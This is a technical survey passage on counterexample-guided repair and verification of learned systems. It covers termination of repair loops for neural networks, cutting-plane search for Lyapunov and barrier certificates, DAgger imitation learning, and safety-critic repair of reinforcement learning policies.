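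The question still appears to be open. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) repeats that the loop has no general termination guarantee. A termination theorem in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) assumes finite sets of constraints and a learner that finds a repair whenever one exists, so it does not cover this case.

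*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) examines whether changing at most k parameters can make a network meet a linear specification. For networks built from units like max(0, z), this question can be written as a statement about real numbers of the form "there are parameters such that for all inputs these polynomial conditions hold". Algorithms that decide all such statements have existed since the mid-twentieth century, though they are far too slow for real networks. The problem is therefore decidable in principle, unlike the earlier case of programs with unbounded variables, but this does not show that the counterexample loop always finishes.

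### Any counterexample, or the worst one

With an early-exit verifier, the loop can run forever even on a linear model with bounded inputs. The earlier example of the network θ − x proves this, because the counterexamples 1/6, 1/4, 3/10 and so on move θ towards 1/2 although it must reach 1. An optimal verifier would return x = 1 at the start, and the loop would end after one patch.

Another remedy, which Boetius and colleagues do not work out for this example, is to keep the early-exit verifier and change the learner. Suppose each patch must leave a margin of 0.1, so that θ − x ≥ 0.1 at every stored counterexample x. Each new counterexample x is larger than the current θ, and the patched θ is at least x + 0.1, so each patch raises θ by more than 0.1. Starting from 0, θ passes 1 by the tenth patch, whichever counterexamples the verifier returns.

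In the sequence above, the counterexample 1/6 raises θ to 0.267, which also fixes 1/4. The next value that still fails, 3/10, raises θ to 0.4, and the one after that, 9/22, raises it to 0.509. No later value in the sequence is then a counterexample, so the verifier has to return a larger value, and at most five more patches complete the repair.

With the margin, the loop may end with θ as high as 1.1 when 1 would have been enough, so the result is no longer guaranteed to be optimal. If θ could not exceed 1, the learner would find no candidate that satisfies the margin, even though θ = 1 is correct.

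The same argument works in many dimensions. Mutapcic and Boyd (2009), in *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*, analyse a loop that stops once the worst violation is below a tolerance V. This is equivalent to demanding a margin of V and stopping at zero violation. If a candidate fails on some input, every later candidate must pass on that input with margin V, so the two candidates' values of f there differ by more than V. If moving the parameters by a distance d changes f by at most G·d, the two candidates are more than V/G apart. This holds for every pair of candidates, and a bounded region can contain only finitely many points that far apart, so the loop terminates.

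For n parameters in a region of radius R, the limit is (2RG/V + 1)^n candidates. (Mutapcic and Boyd omit the 2, but it is needed because their argument packs balls of diameter V/G into the region.) For θ − x with a margin of 0.1, the formula gives 11, which matches one starting value plus ten patches.

The proof does not require f to be linear or convex, so it covers full neural networks with bounded inputs, provided that the weights are bounded and the learner always finds parameters with the required margin. In the example with |x − θ|, a margin of 0.1 ends the loop after five patches. But an ACAS Xu network has 13,305 weights and biases, so even if 2RG/V were only 1, the limit would be 2^13,305, which has 4,006 digits.

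The same argument shows that with an optimal verifier and bounded weights, the worst violation shrinks towards zero even without a margin, because only finitely many rounds can have a worst violation above any given V. The loop may never stop, but it cannot converge to a clearly wrong value, as the early-exit loop did at 1/2. In the |x − θ| example, θ approaches the correct value, 1. An engineer who can accept a tiny violation can therefore stop after finitely many rounds, though a proof of the original specification needs the margin.

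In practice, such loops usually need far fewer rounds than the formula's upper bound. Mutapcic and Boyd chose signal weights for an array of 40 antennas whose positions were uncertain, and their loop met its tolerance in 20 rounds. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) notes that the bound grows exponentially with the number of parameters, but that the loops often come close to the optimum in very few rounds.

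The size of the margin matters for gradient-based learners. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) analyses a stall in which the training error on the stored examples is zero. The gradient is then also zero, so further training changes nothing, even if the verifier still rejects the candidate. The paper's method ties the learner's margin to the amount the verifier requires.

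### What happened when the loop was run

Boetius and colleagues tested both kinds of verifier with the same learner, from an existing repair tool called SpecRepair. For each violated constraint, the learner adds a penalty to the training loss proportional to the size of the violation. If its weight is large enough, this penalty can satisfy a constraint exactly, unlike an extra training example with a squared error. In the earlier example with 1,000 training targets of 2 and a requirement that θ be at least 3, the penalised solution reaches 3 when the weight reaches 2,000. SpecRepair also requires constraints to be satisfied by a margin, which Boetius and colleagues set to 0.0001.

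They modified one verifier, ERAN, so that it could run in either mode, and used it on four kinds of network:

- For ACAS Xu, they repaired the 34 networks that violated the property about distant, slow aircraft.
- MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits. They repaired one small image classifier 50 times, each time for a different group of 25 images. The classification had to stay the same when every pixel changed by up to 0.03.
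- The CollisionDetection network has 20 neurons and predicts whether two particles will collide. They ran 100 repairs, again for stability under small changes to the input.
- The fourth set consisted of 50 networks from database indexes, with 32 neurons each. Such a network predicts which block of a sorted list contains a given number, and it must never be off by more than one block.

On ACAS Xu and MNIST, the optimal verifier needed fewer rounds more often than not, as the theory suggests. It was still slower in most cases, because finding the worst counterexample takes longer than finding an arbitrary one. On the two sets of smaller networks, the choice of verifier rarely changed the running time by more than 30 seconds.

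| Task | Repairs attempted | Success with optimal verifier | Success with early-exit verifier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ACAS Xu | 34 | 82% | 100% |
| MNIST | 50 | 96% | 100% |
| CollisionDetection | 100 | 90% | 90% |
| Database index networks | 50 | 92% | 92% |

The optimal verifier had lower success rates on ACAS Xu and MNIST because each repair was limited to three hours. The other failures occurred when the learner could not remove the counterexamples it already had. Boetius and colleagues saw no run with an exceptionally high number of rounds with either verifier. The repaired ACAS Xu networks typically gave the same advice as the originals on 99.6 per cent of a large grid of inputs.

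On MNIST, a gradient-based falsifier was about ten times faster than the early-exit verifier and sometimes found more severe violations. A loop that ran the falsifier first and then the verifier was the fastest method in 70 per cent of the repairs. On ACAS Xu, the same falsifier generally found no counterexamples, although every network had some.

### Linear models, where the loop is unnecessary

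The second stage of the database indexes consists of linear regression models. Each model predicts a number's position in a sorted list of 190,000, and the prediction must be within a fixed distance of the true position. The error for each requirement is largest at one end of an interval, so two constraints can replace the infinitely many that each requirement would otherwise need. Boetius and colleagues gave all these constraints to a standard quadratic programming solver, which directly finds the best model that satisfies them or proves that none exists.

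They compared this direct method with two counterexample loops, Ouroboros and SpecRepair, on 100 models. With a permitted error of 100 positions, Ouroboros repaired 30 per cent of the models, SpecRepair 58 per cent and the direct method 72 per cent. With 150 positions, the figures were 77, 94 and 97 per cent, in the same order. The direct method is exact apart from a margin of 0.01 against rounding errors, so about 28 per cent of the models had no repair within the 100-position limit. Ouroboros failed to repair another 42 per cent for which a repair existed.

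These failures do not contradict the termination theorem for linear models. Ouroboros adds counterexamples to the training data and refits, so the new model can still fail on them, as in the earlier averaging example. The experiment also limited Ouroboros to five rounds and SpecRepair to two. These limits may explain part of the gap, and the comparison cannot show how either loop would have done with more rounds.

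### Why loops stop without a guarantee

Boetius and colleagues leave open why repair with an early-exit verifier terminates so reliably. The non-termination proofs suggest some of the reasons. For θ − x, repair runs forever only if the verifier returns counterexamples whose violations shrink at just the right rate. A real verifier returns the first failure its search finds, and nothing in that search makes such a sequence likely. SpecRepair's margin of 0.0001 would also eventually break the sequence, though Boetius and colleagues mention margins only as protection against rounding errors.

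Counterexamples also tend to resemble one another. *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that within a small region of inputs, fixing one counterexample often fixed the others. A network with thousands of weights may also have many settings well inside the correct range, whereas the learner in the |x − θ| example always aims for the edge of that range. None of this is a proof, and the evidence comes from small networks. Abate writes that a related use of the loop, to search for proofs about physical systems, "surprisingly works" despite an imprecise learner.

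The number of rounds can vary widely between similar runs. Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin (2024), in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, trained networks to rate how appropriate a household robot's actions are. The networks had 28 inputs, 8 outputs and between 54 and 100 hidden neurons. One specification required the networks to rate mopping the floor as the least appropriate action whenever a child was within 0.6 metres. Another required them never to rate mopping near a person as more appropriate than mopping near an animal.

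In each round, the verifier returned up to 50 counterexamples. For each one, the loop computed the smallest change to the outputs that would satisfy the specification, then added the corrected example and some similar ones to the training data. It then trained a new network from random weights. All 30 combinations of specification, network shape and learning rate (the size of the training steps) ended with a certified network.

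The child rule took between 16 and 65 rounds, and the animal rule between 2 and 136. For one network shape, the animal rule took 2 rounds at a learning rate of 0.01, 97 rounds at 0.001 and 8 rounds at 0.0001. The longest run lasted more than 14 hours, nearly all of it training, and added 118,480 examples to the original 8,840. The loop stopped with a certified network, but the error on the test data rose from 0.06 to 0.161.

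Zavatteri and colleagues acknowledge that their loop might run forever, but argue that it stops with high probability because a large enough network can satisfy the specification and learning theory gives a finite number of examples from which a network can learn it. The argument has gaps because results of this kind usually guarantee a low average error on randomly drawn inputs, while a verifier rejects a network for a single failure, however rare. The counterexamples also aren't drawn at random, since each batch depends on the previous network. Zavatteri and colleagues leave a full analysis to later work.

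### Repairs that stay in one region

Retraining a network invalidates earlier proofs about it. Dong and colleagues avoid this by dividing the inputs into regions and repairing each one separately. If the verifier cannot prove the specification for a region, their method splits the region in half and tries again on each part. If it can't split a region any further, it makes a copy of the network for that region and overrides the outputs of a few neurons in the copy. A gate sends each input to the copy for its region, or to the original network if the region has no copy. Repairing one region therefore leaves the proofs for all the others intact.

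The method limits how many neurons it may override and how often, so every repair attempt ends, though it may fail. In tests on 587 repair tasks across 41 networks, it succeeded on 98.5 per cent of the ACAS Xu tasks, 94.8 per cent of the MNIST tasks and 96.7 per cent of the tasks for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. Repairs took two to seven minutes on average, and the repaired networks agreed with the originals on 97.5 per cent of inputs.

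*Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) also attaches patches to regions. It trains each patch with the verifier's bound for the entire region, so the training signal covers more than the counterexamples found so far. If an adversarial input lies outside every known region, however, the method may infer the wrong requirement for it and apply an unsuitable patch.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes a system for ACAS Xu that needs neither the loop nor retraining because it keeps part of the original lookup table. The verifier checks the network against the table one box of inputs at a time. Wherever it cannot confirm that the two agree, the system stores the table's entries and uses them instead of the network. After one pass over the boxes, the combined system agrees with the table everywhere. In an earlier study of this design, a network of 122 megabytes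 matched the table on 95.4 per cent of inputs, and the stored entries took up 162 kilobytes. The method needs a complete table of correct answers, which ACAS Xu has because its networks began as a compressed version of one.

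## Learning stability proofs for controllers from counterexamples

A controller stabilises a system if the system settles at a chosen resting state, such as a pendulum balanced upright. Simulations confirm this only for the starting points they cover, so engineers want a proof, and a fix loop can search for one. The learner proposes and revises the proof, usually while the controller stays fixed. A counterexample is a state at which the proposed proof fails. As in CEGIS, it remains a valid test of every later proposal.

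### An energy that always falls

The usual proof is a Lyapunov function V, which assigns a number to every state, much as physics assigns an energy. V must be zero at the resting state, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every path the system can take. A system that keeps losing energy eventually comes to rest, and the same reasoning works for V even if V has no physical meaning. We can show that V decreases without calculating the paths, by checking at each state that the system's next movement lowers V.

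Often the check succeeds only within some region around the resting state. The proof then covers the states in that region where V is below its lowest value on the edge. A path that starts at one of these states cannot leave the region, because V would have to rise for the path to reach the edge.

A barrier certificate similarly proves safety. It is a function that is at most zero at every starting state, is positive at every unsafe state, and cannot go from zero to a positive value along any path.

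A spring with friction shows how the loop finds a Lyapunov function. Let x be the spring's position and y its velocity, so that x changes at the rate y, and y at the rate −x − y. The learner considers functions of the form

V = x² + b·xy + y²,

with b between −1 and 1. It starts in the middle, at b = 0, where V is twice the physical energy. This V falls at the rate 2y², so it does not fall at x = 1, y = 0, where the spring is stretched and momentarily still. The verifier returns that state. V changes there at the rate −b, so b must be positive. The learner moves to b = 1/2, the middle of the remaining range. V now falls at the rate x²/2 + xy/2 + 3y²/2, which is positive everywhere except at rest, and the verifier accepts it.

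### Why the learner should propose a central candidate

The counterexample ruled out half the range because the rate of change of V depends linearly on b. Whenever V is a weighted sum of fixed functions, however complicated, its rate of change is likewise linear in the weights. The conditions on V at each state are then linear inequalities in the weights. Each inequality restricts the weights to a half-space, the region on one side of a plane. A rejected candidate lies on the wrong side of the plane for the inequality it violates, or on the plane itself. The set of valid weights is convex, so any mixture of two valid choices is also valid.

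Linear conditions alone do not guarantee that the loop stops, as the network θ − x showed. The learner in that example always chose the smallest θ still allowed, so a counterexample could remove only a tiny part of the range. Suppose instead that θ can be anything from 0 to 1.5 and the learner tries the midpoint of the allowed range, starting with 0.75. Any counterexample raises the lower limit above 0.75, so the next midpoint is above 1.125 and is a correct choice of θ.

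Cutting-plane methods extend this idea to many dimensions. Boyd introduces them in his Stanford lecture slides through bisection, which halves the uncertainty at every step. With several weights, no point guarantees an exact halving, but the centre of gravity comes close. Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 that any plane through the centre of gravity of a convex region leaves at least 1/e (about 37 per cent) of the volume on each side. The worst case is a cone cut parallel to its base. The larger part has 5/9 of the area in two dimensions, where the cone is a triangle, and its share rises towards 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) as the number of dimensions grows.

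Each cut therefore leaves at most 63 per cent of the volume. It leaves even less if the plane misses the centre, because the centre is the rejected candidate and lies on the removed side.

The limit on the number of rounds follows from comparing volumes. Suppose the n weights start in a ball of radius R, and the valid weights include a ball of radius r. The smaller ball has (r/R)ⁿ of the starting volume, and no cut ever removes any of it. After k cuts,

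(r/R)ⁿ ≤ 0.632ᵏ, and therefore k ≤ n·ln(R/r) / 0.459.

With n = 10 and R/r = 100, this gives 10 × 4.605 / 0.459, or about 100 cuts. The more general bound of Mutapcic and Boyd allows about 10²³ candidates for the same n and R/r. The new bound also holds for an early-exit verifier, since any counterexample provides a valid cut.

### Other centres and their bounds

The centre of gravity of a region with many faces is slow to compute, so practical loops use substitutes, such as the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits in the region. Each cut then leaves at most 1 − 1/n of the volume, which limits the same example to 437 cuts.

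Another substitute is the analytic centre, the point at which the product of the distances to all the planes is largest. It is easier to compute, and Boyd, Vandenberghe and Skaf (2008), in *Analytic Center Cutting-Plane Method*, prove that the method converges. Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga (2025), in *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis*, state a bound for n weights in a cube with sides of length 1. If the valid weights include a ball of radius γ, the search ends by the first k for which

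γ²/n ≥ [1/2 + 2n·ln(1 + (k + 1)/(8n²))] / (2n + k + 1).

For n = 10 and γ = 0.01, that analytic-centre bound is about 20 million rounds, whereas the centre-of-gravity bound for the same cube and ball is 98. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) gives an analytic-centre bound of order n³/ε² for a learner that chooses an n × n matrix, where ε is the radius of a ball of valid matrices. Halving the radius roughly quadruples both analytic-centre bounds, but adds only about 15 rounds to the centre-of-gravity bound for ten weights.

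All these bounds assume that a ball of solutions exists. If the loop reaches the limit without success, no ball of that size exists, and the loop can stop. Hsieh and colleagues' algorithm then reports that there is no "γ-robust" Lyapunov function of the chosen form. The system may still be stable, since there may be a valid V that stays valid only under tiny changes to its weights, or one of a different form. Chen and colleagues' algorithm has no such limit built in. It reports failure only when the counterexamples rule out every candidate, which isn't guaranteed to happen even if no solution exists.

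### When there are several ways to fix a counterexample

*Learning fixed-complexity polyhedral Lyapunov functions from counterexamples* (Berger and Sankaranarayanan, 2022) studies systems that switch between several linear rules depending on their state. Some of these systems are stable but have no polynomial Lyapunov function, so the paper searches for a polyhedral one, whose value at each state is the largest of m linear functions, called pieces.

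Suppose piece 1 is the largest at some state and does not fall there. The learner can change piece 1 so that it is positive and falls at that state, or make one of the other pieces larger than piece 1 there. Each of these m repairs is a linear condition, but the set of candidates that satisfy at least one of them is not convex. The algorithm therefore builds a tree with a branch for each repair, and the remaining candidates within each branch form a convex set.

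In the first version of the algorithm, the learner may propose any candidate that satisfies the conditions in its branch. If this version stops, its answer is correct, whether it returns a Lyapunov function or reports that none with m pieces exists. But it can run forever, for the same reason that the loop for θ − x can.

In the second version, the learner proposes the centre of the largest ellipsoid in the branch's region, and the algorithm abandons a branch once its region is too small to contain a ball of radius ε. Each step down the tree now removes at least a fixed fraction of the region's volume, so every branch has a limited length and the algorithm must stop. It either returns a valid function or concludes that no "ε-robust" one exists, meaning one that stays valid when its coefficients change by up to ε. The algorithm is not complete, because it may discard a valid function that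 is less robust.

The guarantee is too loose to be a useful time limit. With four pieces, two state variables and ε = 0.01, the formula allows a tree 275 steps deep, which would have about 10¹⁶⁶ nodes if it had four branches at every step. Some growth like this is expected because Berger and Sankaranarayanan also prove that deciding whether a polyhedral Lyapunov function exists is NP-hard, even with two pieces. In practice, they found a four-piece function for an oscillator that has no polynomial one. For another two-dimensional system, they found an eight-piece function in about 60 seconds on a laptop. That run used the centre of the largest ball that fits in the region, which is quicker to compute but has a weaker guarantee.

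*Synthesizing Min-Max Control Barrier Functions For Switched Affine Systems* (2025) adapts the argument to barrier functions. It proves that, for n state variables and k pieces, the loop terminates within a number of rounds on the order of nk raised to a power that grows like (n + 1)²k². Each round also requires solving a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

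### Neural controllers with a simple proof

The guarantee still holds when the controller is a neural network, provided that V keeps its simple form. Chen and colleagues treat systems that move in discrete steps, so V must be lower after each step than before it. The learner needs only the next state for each stored state, which it computes by running the network, so the conditions on the weights of V remain linear. Only the verifier has to encode the network. It represents each neuron max(0, z) with a binary variable and solves a mixed-integer program to find the state where V rises most.

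Chen and colleagues tested a double integrator, a simple model of an object that a force pushes along a line, and a pendulum beside an elastic wall. Each system has two state variables. The networks, with 30 and 40 hidden neurons, imitated model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead before every action. For each system, they searched for the largest scaled copy of a reference region in which the loop could find a proof.

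| System | Form of V | Region, relative to reference | Rounds | Solver time |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Double integrator | Quadratic | 0.89 | 10 | 9.8 s |
| Double integrator | Piecewise quadratic | 1.00 | 5 | 51.4 s |
| Pendulum | Quadratic | 0.81 | 10 | 9.9 s |
| Pendulum | Piecewise quadratic | 1.00 | 9 | 124.2 s |

The piecewise quadratic functions depend on both the current state and the next one. Learning them took fewer rounds and they covered more states, but each check took much longer because the verifier had to analyze the network over two steps.

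*Learning Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems*, a companion paper by the same group (Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020), applied the loop directly to model predictive controllers. For a two-dimensional system, the loop proved in four rounds and 1.7 seconds that no quadratic function would work, and in seven rounds and 28 seconds that looking one step ahead would not help either. The theory does not guarantee that the loop will detect when no solution exists, but it did in both cases. It then found a function that looks two steps ahead, taking 14 rounds and 4,380 seconds with one description of the controller. With a more compact description, it took 20 rounds but only 369 seconds, because the verifier needed 64 yes-or-no variables per step instead of 211.

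An established method that uses no counterexamples solved the same two-dimensional problem in 39 seconds. It failed on a four-dimensional system, where the loop succeeded in nine rounds and 681 seconds.

### Systems without known equations

Hsieh and colleagues' loop can put the system in any state and observe how it moves. It does not need the system's equations, but it does need a Lipschitz bound, which limits how much the motion can differ between nearby states.

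The verifier divides the region into triangles, or tetrahedra in three dimensions, with a sample at each corner. From these samples and the Lipschitz bound, it calculates how fast V could rise anywhere inside each piece. If V might rise at some state, the verifier samples that state. If V does not fall there, the learner receives a genuine counterexample. If V does fall, the triangle was too large, and the verifier divides the region more finely. CEGAR separates genuine from spurious counterexamples in the same way. The verifier stops when the triangles reach a minimum size, so the loop can also end with a candidate that it has neither proved nor refuted.

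The loop certified the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-dimensional test system, in one round, using 1.6 seconds and fewer than 500 samples. An earlier method with evenly spaced samples used nine million. The loop also certified a vehicle with a neural controller, but it failed on a pendulum with a neural controller. The pendulum controller's output changes so sharply with its input that the Lipschitz bound was around 10,000, and the proof would have needed triangles less than 0.0001 across. A separate check using the pendulum's equations confirmed that the candidate was valid.

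In another experiment, Hsieh and colleagues tested eight systems with two or three state variables, each in regions of radius 1, 5 and 10. Of the 24 runs, 18 produced a proof, taking one to seven rounds and between 0.8 seconds and 47 minutes. The other six ran out of time or samples before the verifier could confirm the last candidate, though that candidate was valid in all six.

Hsieh and colleagues capped these runs at 40 rounds, and no run reached the cap. Reaching it would have shown very little. By their formula, 40 failures with three weights rule out only a ball of solutions with a radius of about 0.45, and the largest ball that fits in the cube has a radius of 0.5.

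### When the proof is also a neural network

A fixed formula for V may be too simple for a complicated system, and a neural network is more flexible. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) points out that networks can represent any continuous function, including a valid certificate. That helps answer whether a solution exists, but it does not show that a loop will find one.

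The volume argument fails because the valid weights no longer form a convex set. Two neurons are enough to show this. Let

V(x) = max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x)

for a system that always moves towards zero along a line. The weights (1, −1) give V = |x|, which is a valid Lyapunov function, and so do the weights (−1, 1). Halfway between them is (0, 0), where V is zero everywhere and proves nothing. The verifier can reject (0, 0) with the state x = 1, where V must be positive. This requires w₁ > 0 or w₂ > 0, so the counterexample removes only a quarter of the square of possible weights around (0, 0). No straight cut can remove (0, 0) and keep all the solutions, because it lies between two of them. A tree like Berger and Sankaranarayanan's could handle two neurons, but the number of branches would quickly become unmanageable in a larger network.

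Hsieh and colleagues find the same difference among earlier loops. Those with a termination proof use cutting planes, while FOSSIL, a widely used tool for neural certificates, has no such proof. No comparable bound on the number of rounds appears to be known for neural certificates trained by gradient descent. A loop that trains them this way is still sound, but it may never finish.

Recent work mostly tries to make the search easier. *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2026) subtracts the network's output at the resting state from its output everywhere, so V is always zero at the resting state and the learner has one fewer condition to satisfy. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses three fast search methods alongside the verifier to find counterexamples. It handles the area around the resting state separately,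 with a quadratic function whose rate of change at distance d from that state is at most −(λ − Kd)d², where λ and K are constants that depend on the system. This bound is negative for 0 < d < λ/K, so the network is needed only to prove that every path reaches that small area.

The loop in *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (2026) deals with systems whose motion depends on their past, so each counterexample is a stretch of history instead of a single state. The loop "terminates once no counterexamples are found", but this stopping rule does not guarantee that it will ever terminate. The paper uses symmetry to reduce the verifier's work. In a star-shaped network of identical parts around a hub, the verifier checks only the hub and one of the parts. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) warns that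 such loops scale poorly as certificates, controllers and the number of state variables grow.

Some methods avoid neural certificates but still lack the cutting-plane guarantee. *Symbolic Reduction for Formal Synthesis of Global Lyapunov Functions* (2025) describes a loop that chooses the coefficients of V with a linear program. The conditions are linear, as the theory requires, but a linear program usually has its solution at a corner of the allowed region, where a cut may remove very little. *Computing Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (2025) also uses half-space cuts, but applies them to the set of safe states rather than the set of candidates. Each cut removes the counterexample and a small margin around it, and the procedure stops at a preset maximum number of cuts.

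*Neural-NPV Control* (2026) trains the controller together with V and keeps a buffer of states that violate the conditions, which it uses for further training. A joint search like this would lose convexity even if the controller and V both had simple formulas, because V's rate of change contains products of the controller's parameters and V's weights. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that extending their own loop to controllers would produce ones that are only barely stable, since the search stops at the first one that passes.

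*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) separates training from verification. It first trains the controller and the certificate against difficult cases, then fixes both and searches for the largest region in which the verifier can prove the conditions. The search starts at about 95 per cent of the largest possible value of V and narrows the range by bisection. A falsifier rejects some sizes before the verifier checks them. Bisection to a chosen precision takes a known number of steps, so only the individual checks are open-ended. If a check fails, the certified region is smaller, but training does not restart.

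## Repairing control policies trained by imitation or reinforcement

The loops that search for stability proofs usually keep the controller fixed. When the policy is at fault, the learner has to change it, and each change also alters the states the policy will meet later. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) identifies this interaction between policy and states over time as a main reason methods for checking ordinary networks cannot be applied directly to policies.

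Suppose a policy drives a kart round a track with two bends. Starting on the left, the kart takes both bends safely and enters the second at 18 metres per second. Starting on the right, it leaves the track at the first bend. An engineer patches the steering at the first bend to make karts take a wider, faster line. Karts from both positions now clear that bend, but they enter the second at 22 metres per second. Nobody has tested the policy at that speed, and the karts run off the track at the second bend.

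The patch did not change the policy's response at the second bend, but it broke the left-hand start, which used to work. For a network with a fixed input-output specification, such a local patch would leave every proof about other inputs intact. A policy's earlier actions, however, affect the inputs it receives later, so a counterexample is usually a starting state, and checking a fix means running the whole episode again.

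The mistake may also come well before the failure. If a car is going too fast to avoid a collision by braking, no patch to its current action will help, and the loop has to change what the car did several steps earlier.

### DAgger: asking an expert about the policy's own mistakes

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert's actions, normally in states that the expert visited. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε in each such state. One error can take it to a state the expert never visited, and it may then keep making mistakes until the episode ends. An episode of T steps has T chances for a first mistake, each of which can lead to as many as T mistakes, so the expected number can reach about T²ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is 10 mistakes per episode, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not compound.

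Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, tackle this with a loop called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches.
2. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
3. Add the answers to the data from all earlier rounds.
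4. Train the next policy on the whole collection.

The expert usually controls the system in the first round and can control it for a shrinking share of the steps in later rounds. After a chosen number of rounds, the loop returns the policy that performed best in validation. The loop has no natural stopping point because the expert corrects individual actions but never certifies a policy.

The guarantee for DAgger concerns regret. Let ℓᵢ(π) be the average error of a policy π on the states that the policy of round i visited. After N rounds, the average regret is

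(1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(πᵢ) − min over π of (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(π).

The first term is the average error the policies made on states they reached themselves. The second is the average error the best single policy, chosen with hindsight, would have made on the same states. For example, three policies with errors of 0.30, 0.12 and 0.06 have an average error of 0.16. If the best single policy would have averaged 0.05, the regret is the difference, 0.11. A learner is "no-regret" if its regret tends to zero as N grows.

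Once the regret is close to zero, the policies' average error on the states they visit is close to ε_N, the error of the best single policy. At least one policy in the sequence must do as well as the average, so its error on the states it visits is about ε_N and its mistakes do not compound as before. Its total cost exceeds the expert's by at most uTε_N plus a constant, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small. If one wrong action ruins the whole episode, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than for ordinary imitation.

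Ross and colleagues assume that the error measure is bounded and strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least some minimum amount in every direction. Squared error for a linear policy, with a penalty on large weights, has this curvature, but the error of a neural network is generally not convex in its weights. The basic theorem also assumes unlimited episodes in each round and a number of rounds roughly proportional to T. With only a few episodes per round, the proof requires on the order of T² rounds, and the result holds only with high probability.

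Failures can still remain. An ε_N of 0.001 over 100 steps allows a mistake in up to one episode in ten. If no available policy can copy the expert well, ε_N is large. DAgger keeps old examples without requiring the new policy to fit them, so the other examples can also outweigh the correction for a rare failure, as they did under squared-error retraining in the earlier example with 1,000 targets of 2.

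The policies don't have to converge either. If the error measure also has a bounded slope, the policies of rounds n and n + 1 differ by at most a constant divided by n, because each new batch is a smaller share of the data. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, so the policies could drift indefinitely in ever smaller steps.

DAgger worked much better than copying the expert's own runs when Ross and colleagues trained a linear policy to steer in the racing game Super Tux Kart. A human was the expert, and each round used one lap of about 1,000 examples. Ordinary imitation did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were all alike and included no examples of recovering from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track.

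In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A policy trained only on the expert's runs often got stuck against obstacles, in positions missing from the data. DAgger added those positions to the data, and after 20 rounds Mario covered an average of about 3,000 units per stage. The stages averaged 4,200 to 4,300 units, so many runs still ended early.

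### Repairing a policy together with its safety critic

In reinforcement learning, the policy learns by trial and error from a numerical reward instead of copying an expert. Removing a counterexample requires knowing how a change in the weights affects safety later in the episode. Simulating each episode in full takes a lot of computation, and the gradient can grow very large when it passes through the same policy many times.

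*Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, by Boetius and Leue, proposes replacing this calculation with a safety critic, a network that predicts the smallest safety margin along the episode that follows from a given state. A negative value is a predicted violation. The loop trains the critic to give negative values to the known counterexamples, then changes the policy until the critic gives them values of zero or more. If any of these starting states still leads to a violation, the loop repeats both updates. Otherwise, it searches for new counterexamples.

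The paper reports no experiments, so there is no evidence yet of how often this loop stops or how good the repaired policies are. The effects of a wrong critic can still be worked out from the design:

- If the critic rates a failing start as safe, the policy update has nothing to correct. The check finds that the failure is still there, and the loop goes back to the critic. The error costs rounds, and could cost termination.
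- If the critic rates a safe start as unsafe, the learner may give up reward for nothing, or reject a policy that was already correct.
- Neither error can make the loop certify an unsafe policy as long as a verifier has the last word. If the loop accepted the critic's own verdict instead, its conclusion would be a prediction about safety and could be false.

Boetius and Leue also describe how the critic can make the loop oscillate. Suppose a robot hits a post if it steers left and a wall if it steers right, while going straight is safe. The policy first steers left, and the critic learns that this is dangerous. The policy then steers right, and the robot hits the wall. If the critic trains only on current failures, it may stop rating left turns as dangerous, and the policy can return to its original weights and steer left again. To avoid this, they keep earlier unsafe episodes in the critic's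 training data, much as the alarm's learner in the first section had to keep both readings.

### Protecting the starting states that already work

DAgger and the safety-critic loop store failures. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that also records successes. The method divides the starting states into small regions and runs a verifier on each. The task, called Repair with Preservation, is to fix as many failing regions as possible without losing any verified one. The original policy always meets the preservation requirement, so a solution exists, though it may not repair any failing region.

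Their algorithm, Incremental Simulated Annealing Repair (ISAR), works on one failing region at a time. It makes small random changes to the network's weights and keeps those that raise a score. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting trapped, but does so less and less often. The score is

average margin in the failing region + λ × average log(margin) in the protected regions,

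where the margin measures how far an episode is from violating the specification, and λ sets the balance between repair and protection. The logarithm acts as a barrier. A protected start with a margin of 1 contributes 0, one with a margin of 0.1 contributes −2.3, and one with a margin of 0.01 contributes −4.6. A start that fails outright gets a fixed penalty, for example −1,000.

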